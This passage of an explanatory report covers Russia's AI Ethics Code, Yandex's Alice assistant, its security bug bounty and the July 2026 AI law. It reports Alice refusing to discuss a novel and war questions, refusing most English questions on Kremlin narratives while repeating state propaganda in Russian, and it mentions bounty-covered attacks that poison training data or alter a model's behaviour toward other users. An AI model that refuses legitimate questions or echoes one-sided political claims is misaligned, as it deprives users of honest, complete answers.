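- safety = 1 − *u*(1 − *r*)

If *u* is 20% and the model answers everything, it scores 80% for safety and zero for censorship. If it refuses half the questions at random, safety rises to 90% and censorship to 50%, although the answers it still gives are no safer. A real filter scores higher on a safety test than random refusal at the same rate, because it targets the questions most likely to produce unsafe answers.

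So the Ghent study and the benchmark are compatible, and the benchmark gives little reason to think YandexGPT was safer in the ordinary sense. In English, where it refused less in the Ghent test, its benchmark safety score was 80.3%, the lowest of the 12.

### What Yandex paid testers to find

In April 2025 Yandex began paying outside researchers to report security flaws in its generative AI, including Alice. Yandex's *AI / ML Security* gives the rules as of that September. The largest rewards, up to $11,000, were for flaws that let an attacker corrupt a model's training data or obtain sensitive data such as another person's conversations. Yandex offered up to $5,500 for flaws that let them change how a model behaved towards other users.

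The programme excluded ethical issues, which it defined to include bias, discrimination, distorted facts and "incorrect or incomplete responses". It might pay a researcher thousands of dollars for showing that an outsider could skew Alice's answers, but not for showing that the answers were already skewed. Researchers could report that kind of problem by clicking the thumbs-down icon or writing to customer support.

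The exclusion was reasonable in some respects. Every language model makes factual errors constantly, so a bounty on them would have no natural limit, and a security flaw is usually easier to prove and fix than an incomplete answer. On the subjects that worried Krainov, a more complete answer might be illegal. But he had also argued in 2021 that discrimination can enter a model without its developers noticing. Outsiders are well placed to catch it, yet the bounty offered them no reward for reporting it.

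### Alice AI

Yandex introduced Alice AI, the successor to the YandexGPT family, in October 2025. CNews' *Большое обновление «Алисы AI»* (2026) reported a large update in June 2026 to the assistant's language, search and multimodal models. Alice AI now carries tasks through to completion, adapts to the user's conversational style and remembers important points from conversations. The Code's rule on discrimination is more relevant than it was in 2023, because an assistant that remembers its users' opinions could in principle vary its answers according to them.

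The filter seems to have remained in place after the model changed. T-invariant described Alice's refusal to discuss *Summer in a Pioneer Tie* while Russia was debating an AI law that may take effect in September 2027.

Alice may also have begun to answer questions about the war differently. Respublica describes a test on seven Kremlin narratives in which Alice refused to answer 86% of the time in English, or six questions out of seven. In Russian it never refused, and it repeated state propaganda 86% of the time, for example by blaming Ukraine for starting the war. The article does not identify the testers or date the test. It also reports that a Russian state academy, RANEPA, ranked Alice first for agreement with the state's "national values". If the test is sound, Alice has moved in Russian from refusing to answer, which Krainov defended, towards giving the single answer Ashmanov wanted.

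## How the Code was applied, and the move towards law, 2022 to 2026

The Code sets no penalty for violations, so the most Yandex can lose under it is its reputation, whatever Alice says or declines to say. Instead of penalties, the Code has a small apparatus run by its signatories.

Kommersant reported in 2021 that a company that signs the Code has two months to appoint an AI ethics officer or set up an internal ethics commission. The officer is an employee who makes sure the company follows the Code. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional article from a conference in Nizhny Novgorod, says these officers are eligible to join the Commission, which admits signatories, keeps the public register and issues recommendations. The Commission can therefore include employees of organisations it might have to judge.

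Anyone can use a form on the Code's website to ask the Commission a question or report unethical use of AI. AI Alliance Russia promises to review each message and reply, and it publishes answers to the most common questions. Neither of the two questions on the home page concerns a particular company.

There is no known case of the Commission reprimanding or removing a signatory. The website lists nearly fifty events since 2021, mostly signings, forums, awards and new documents. An association might not publicise an expulsion, so the list is weak evidence by itself. But the best-known criticism of signatories, the attacks on Yandex and VK over their chatbots in 2024, came from politicians and officials outside the Commission.

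### Yandex's seats

Andrey Neznamov of Sber, who presented the draft Code in 2021, chairs the Commission. Its executive secretary in 2024, Sofia Fokina, also worked at Sber. The Commission had ten members in 2022 and 23 by April 2026. Five people, including Krainov of Yandex, were members on both dates.

Krainov also heads the working group on best practices, a job he at first shared with Elena Suragina of MTS. The group collects examples of how organisations have handled ethical problems and decides whether to include them in the Code. The original plan was to collect both the best and worst practices, but the group's title mentions only the best.

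Alexander Gavrilin of Yandex joined the same group and another on risk assessment, which was to develop the method that clause 2.1 of the Code calls for. According to AI Alliance Russia, Krainov, Igor Alekseev of Yandex and Alexander Vysotsky of Yandex Go were in an early group on recommendation services, the algorithms that choose what users see next. Krainov later joined the group on education.

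Another group is supposed to work out criteria for complying with the Code and then assess signatories against them. Neznamov is a member, but nobody from Yandex is. No assessment of a named company by this group seems to be public.

Yandex has had a say in what counts as good practice and how to measure risk, while Sber has held the chair. The membership lists do not show who argued for what.

### What the Commission published

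The Commission's first recommendation, in 2023, was on self-driving cars and the "trolley problem", the question of whose life a car should put first when it cannot avoid a collision. Yandex had a direct interest, because it was already testing such cars. But binding rules governed those tests, and they dealt with far more common problems than the trolley problem. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes a government resolution of March 2022 that let a Yandex subsidiary test cars in parts of Moscow and two other places with a test driver on board. Cars with nobody inside could run only in Innopolis and the Skolkovo innovation centre. A 2024 law then required companies in such experiments to insure themselves against harming people or property, and provided for a commission to investigate any harm.

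By mid-2024 the Commission had added recommendations on the transparency of algorithms and on digital imitations of people, which are synthetic copies of someone's voice, appearance or manner. It has also produced guidelines on recommendation services, and declarations on generative AI, robotics and the responsible export of technology.

The Commission's two published answers are more concrete. In one, the Commission considers it desirable to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but opposes requiring this in every case because disclosure is sometimes unjustified or the use of AI is already obvious. This follows the narrow approach of clause 2.5.

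The other answer, about trusting generative AI and AI-powered search, explains that a search engine finds relevant documents and generative AI then composes an answer from them. It advises people to verify everything and look for primary sources. The explanation fits AI search better than a plain chatbot, which can answer without finding any documents. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the checking to users and helps little when a chatbot refuses to answer.

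### The White Paper of 2024

The Commission's longest work is *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (Neznamov, 2024). Neznamov was its editor-in-chief and Krainov its scientific editor. More than 90 experts contributed, according to Global Digital Forum. The book is organised around 42 questions, chosen using international documents, surveys and the opinions of developers and users. Krainov's working group had already discussed many of them. The editors describe the book as a starting point for discussion and do not claim to have universal answers.

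The White Paper covers a wider range of risks than the Code. It has a question each on unemployment, social scoring and mass surveillance, none of which appear in the Code. Other questions cover how to keep false information out of training data and how to limit the spread of misleading AI-generated material. These questions bring the White Paper closer to the UNESCO recommendation, although asking whether a social rating is ethical is much weaker than opposing one.

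Generative AI has its own chapter, with five questions:

- whether people can trust information from generative AI and AI-based search
- whether it is ethical to synthesise human speech
- whether it is ethical to use generative AI in art and design
- whether it is ethical to leave AI-made content unlabelled
- whether generative AI will affect standards of beauty and fashion

Education gets seven questions, including one on whether a teacher may lower a student's grade on suspicion of using AI.

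None of the 42 questions is about strong AI or self-improving AI, the subjects of clause 2.9. By 2024 the Commission was focusing on tools that people already used, which is understandable in a practical guide. But it was an odd time to drop those subjects, because language models had become far more general since 2021.

The question closest to Yandex's difficulties is number 38, on whether it is necessary to limit topics and moderate toxic content when people communicate through AI. It appears between questions on psychological help and emotional attachment, so the editors were probably thinking more about users' wellbeing than about politics. Krainov had defended Alice's refusals on political topics in May of that year.

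### What the signatures count

Chernyshenko hoped for about 100 signatories by the end of 2021, but the Code probably fell short, because the Alliance's list of events shows no further signings between that November and the middle of 2022. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reports that 423 organisations, more than half of the new total of 820, signed at a single technology congress that September.

| Date | Signatories | Source |
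|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 25 | Kommersant |
| 2023 | more than 200 | AI Alliance Russia |
| September 2024 | 820 | DataGuidance |
| Mid-2025 | more than 900 | Global Digital Forum |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | AI Alliance Russia |

The numbers show that organisations are willing to sign, that the Alliance is good at recruiting them, and that the Code has some reach abroad, since more than 50 of the signatories in 2025 were international companies. But signing requires almost nothing of an organisation, and a small consultancy counts the same as Yandex in the total. If the Commission never removes anyone, the total will keep rising however badly signatories behave. A better measure would be how many signatories have a working ethics officer, or have changed or withdrawn a product because of the Code. The Alliance gives no such figures beside its total.

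The number of signatories could still matter if it helped the Code become business custom, as Ibragimov of MTS had hoped. But companies would also have to follow the rules in practice, and a register cannot show whether they do.

### Codes for medicine and finance

In 2025 codes for particular sectors began to develop from the general principles. The AI Alliance presented one for medicine and healthcare, with a signing ceremony on 25 April. The Commission already had a working group on medicine, but it included no one from Yandex.

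The Bank of Russia followed in July with a voluntary code for the financial market. According to Kuznetsov (2025) in the trade magazine *Bankovskoye Obozreniye*, the code recommends that companies monitor the quality of AI systems, manage their risks, tell customers about their use of AI and label AI-generated information. Nikita Khudov, deputy head of the AI Alliance, called the code only a first step. He wanted its principles built into how companies train models, make decisions and control what the models do.

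The central bank's code could prove the more powerful of the two, because the bank supervises the companies the code addresses. Denis Khleborodov, founder of the firm Cloud X, told Kuznetsov that the code might eventually become mandatory, as some of the bank's cybersecurity recommendations had. The AI Alliance has no comparable power over hospitals or software developers.

### Binding rules arrive piece by piece

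In a 2021 interview with Kommersant, Chernyshenko answered a question about the Code by ruling out compulsion "until we see direct risks". He also said that officials had begun drafting regulations for healthcare and transport, so his answer did not rule out laws on AI.

Recommendation services became subject to binding rules within two years of the Code. According to Neznamov and colleagues, a federal law of 31 July 2023 requires websites to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms, publish how they work and give a contact address for legal notices. It also forbids using the algorithms in ways that violate people's rights. The Commission's group on recommendation services, which included three members from Yandex companies, had been working since 2022.

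A general AI law took longer. Dmitry Grishin, co-founder of Mail.ru, had proposed a law on robots in 2016, mainly to start a debate. Public discussion of a broader draft began in February 2025. Meanwhile, the AI Alliance prepared a new regulatory framework up to 2030 to replace the government's concept, which had expired at the end of 2024. Neznamov and colleagues, all at Sberbank, favoured a "hybrid" of laws, ethical rules and technical standards that would vary by sector. They contrasted this with the European Union's single AI Act.

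The draft published on 18 March 2026 looked much more like a single act. It covered the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). T-invariant objected most to its rules on liability. Users would have had to use AI only for lawful purposes and not bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would have been liable for illegal output if they knew or should have known it was possible, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. T-invariant expected Yandex and Sber to be able to prove they had taken such measures, but doubted that small developers could afford to.

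The Russian Bar Association also criticised the draft, saying it focused too much on state control and too little on business, T-invariant reported. The presidential council on civil legislation criticised it too, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The government made substantial concessions. ComNews's *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ* (2026) reports that the June version dropped the duty to train models only on Russian data, the separate category of "trusted" models, and the ban on cross-border AI, which many had feared would block foreign chatbots. The business reaction, given in the headline of BFM.ru's *«Многие опасения бизнеса были услышаны»* (2026), was that many of companies' fears had been heard.

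Natalia Kaspersky, whose company InfoWatch had signed the Code on the first day, criticised the revised AI bill. Critics thought that it failed to protect citizens' rights and might entrench the largest companies, according to BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026). German Klimenko, who chairs the council of a digital economy fund, denied in an interview with BFM.ru (2026) that the law would hand the market to Yandex and Sber. He said large companies would get only critical infrastructure.

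Neither Yandex nor the AI Alliance appears to have taken a public position on the final text, so it is hard to tell whether they asked for the changes they stood to gain from.

### The law of July 2026

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 8 July 2026, and Putin signed it on 26 July. It regulates "large foundation models", defined as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Any modern chatbot like Yandex's is well above that threshold.

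The main duties are nevertheless optional in a sense. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that they fall only on developers of models with *sovereign* or *national* status. These developers must secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation good enough for someone to assess the models' safety.

For either status, the model's developer must be a Russian company controlled by the Russian state or by a Russian citizen with no other citizenship. Yandex's sale to Russian investors in 2024 should make this condition easier to meet. The model's answers and data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model also needs confirmation that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

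A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to reproduce the entire process of building it, including training. A national model may use open foreign components, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). When the June draft came out, SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) matched Sber with the sovereign category and Yandex with the national one. That would put Yandex in the category without the reproducibility requirement. Yandex's own principles emphasize a different kind of reproducibility, the ability to repeat a model's conclusions rather than the process of building it.

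Developers with either status can get state support and access to training data, and may train on lawfully obtained or freely accessible works without infringing copyright. The government can also reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for these models, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The Code had offered a similar bargain to signatories seeking support, but the law's benefits are much larger and a company has to pass a test to get them.

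The values requirement is the biggest change from the Code, which only asked developers to respect traditions and cultural values. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said it was important to "give Russian AI its own color". The requirement's effect depends largely on how the government checks a model. An assessor could accept a chatbot that refuses to discuss Bucha, or could demand the single approved answer that Ashmanov wanted in 2024.

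Under the Code, a person must always answer for harm caused by an AI system, but the final law omits the draft's detailed division of liability. The omission removed a possible new ground for prosecuting developers, but also the defence that they had taken exhaustive measures. The laws that Krainov feared in 2024 still apply, so Yandex has as much reason as before to keep its filter.

The labelling rules are also mild. People who use large models to make audio or video have the right to mark it as AI-made, and large websites have to provide a way to do so. The title of the Code's clause 2.9 treats self-improvement as something to control, while the law's definition of AI includes it among the abilities such technology may have, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026).

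The measures in this law are mostly industrial policy, so Chernyshenko's condition of "direct risks" does not explain the law well. The law's explanatory note mentions the safety of individuals, society and the state, but also faster development, technological independence and more efficient government. Chernyshenko was still citing the Code in September 2026, so the government evidently did not regard the law as a replacement for it.

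The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on sovereign and national models, developers' duties and labelling start only on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group lists no such delay for the duty of large foundation model providers to tell users who owns the rights to what they create with the model, and on what terms they can use and keep the results. As of December 2026, that duty appears to apply to Yandex, while the requirements for sovereign and national models do not yet. Government by-laws will settle how assessors confirm a model's values and which of a national model's features a Russian company must control. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expected the first by-laws in the autumn. Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, said in July that parliament would have to return to the law's main provisions before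 the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).
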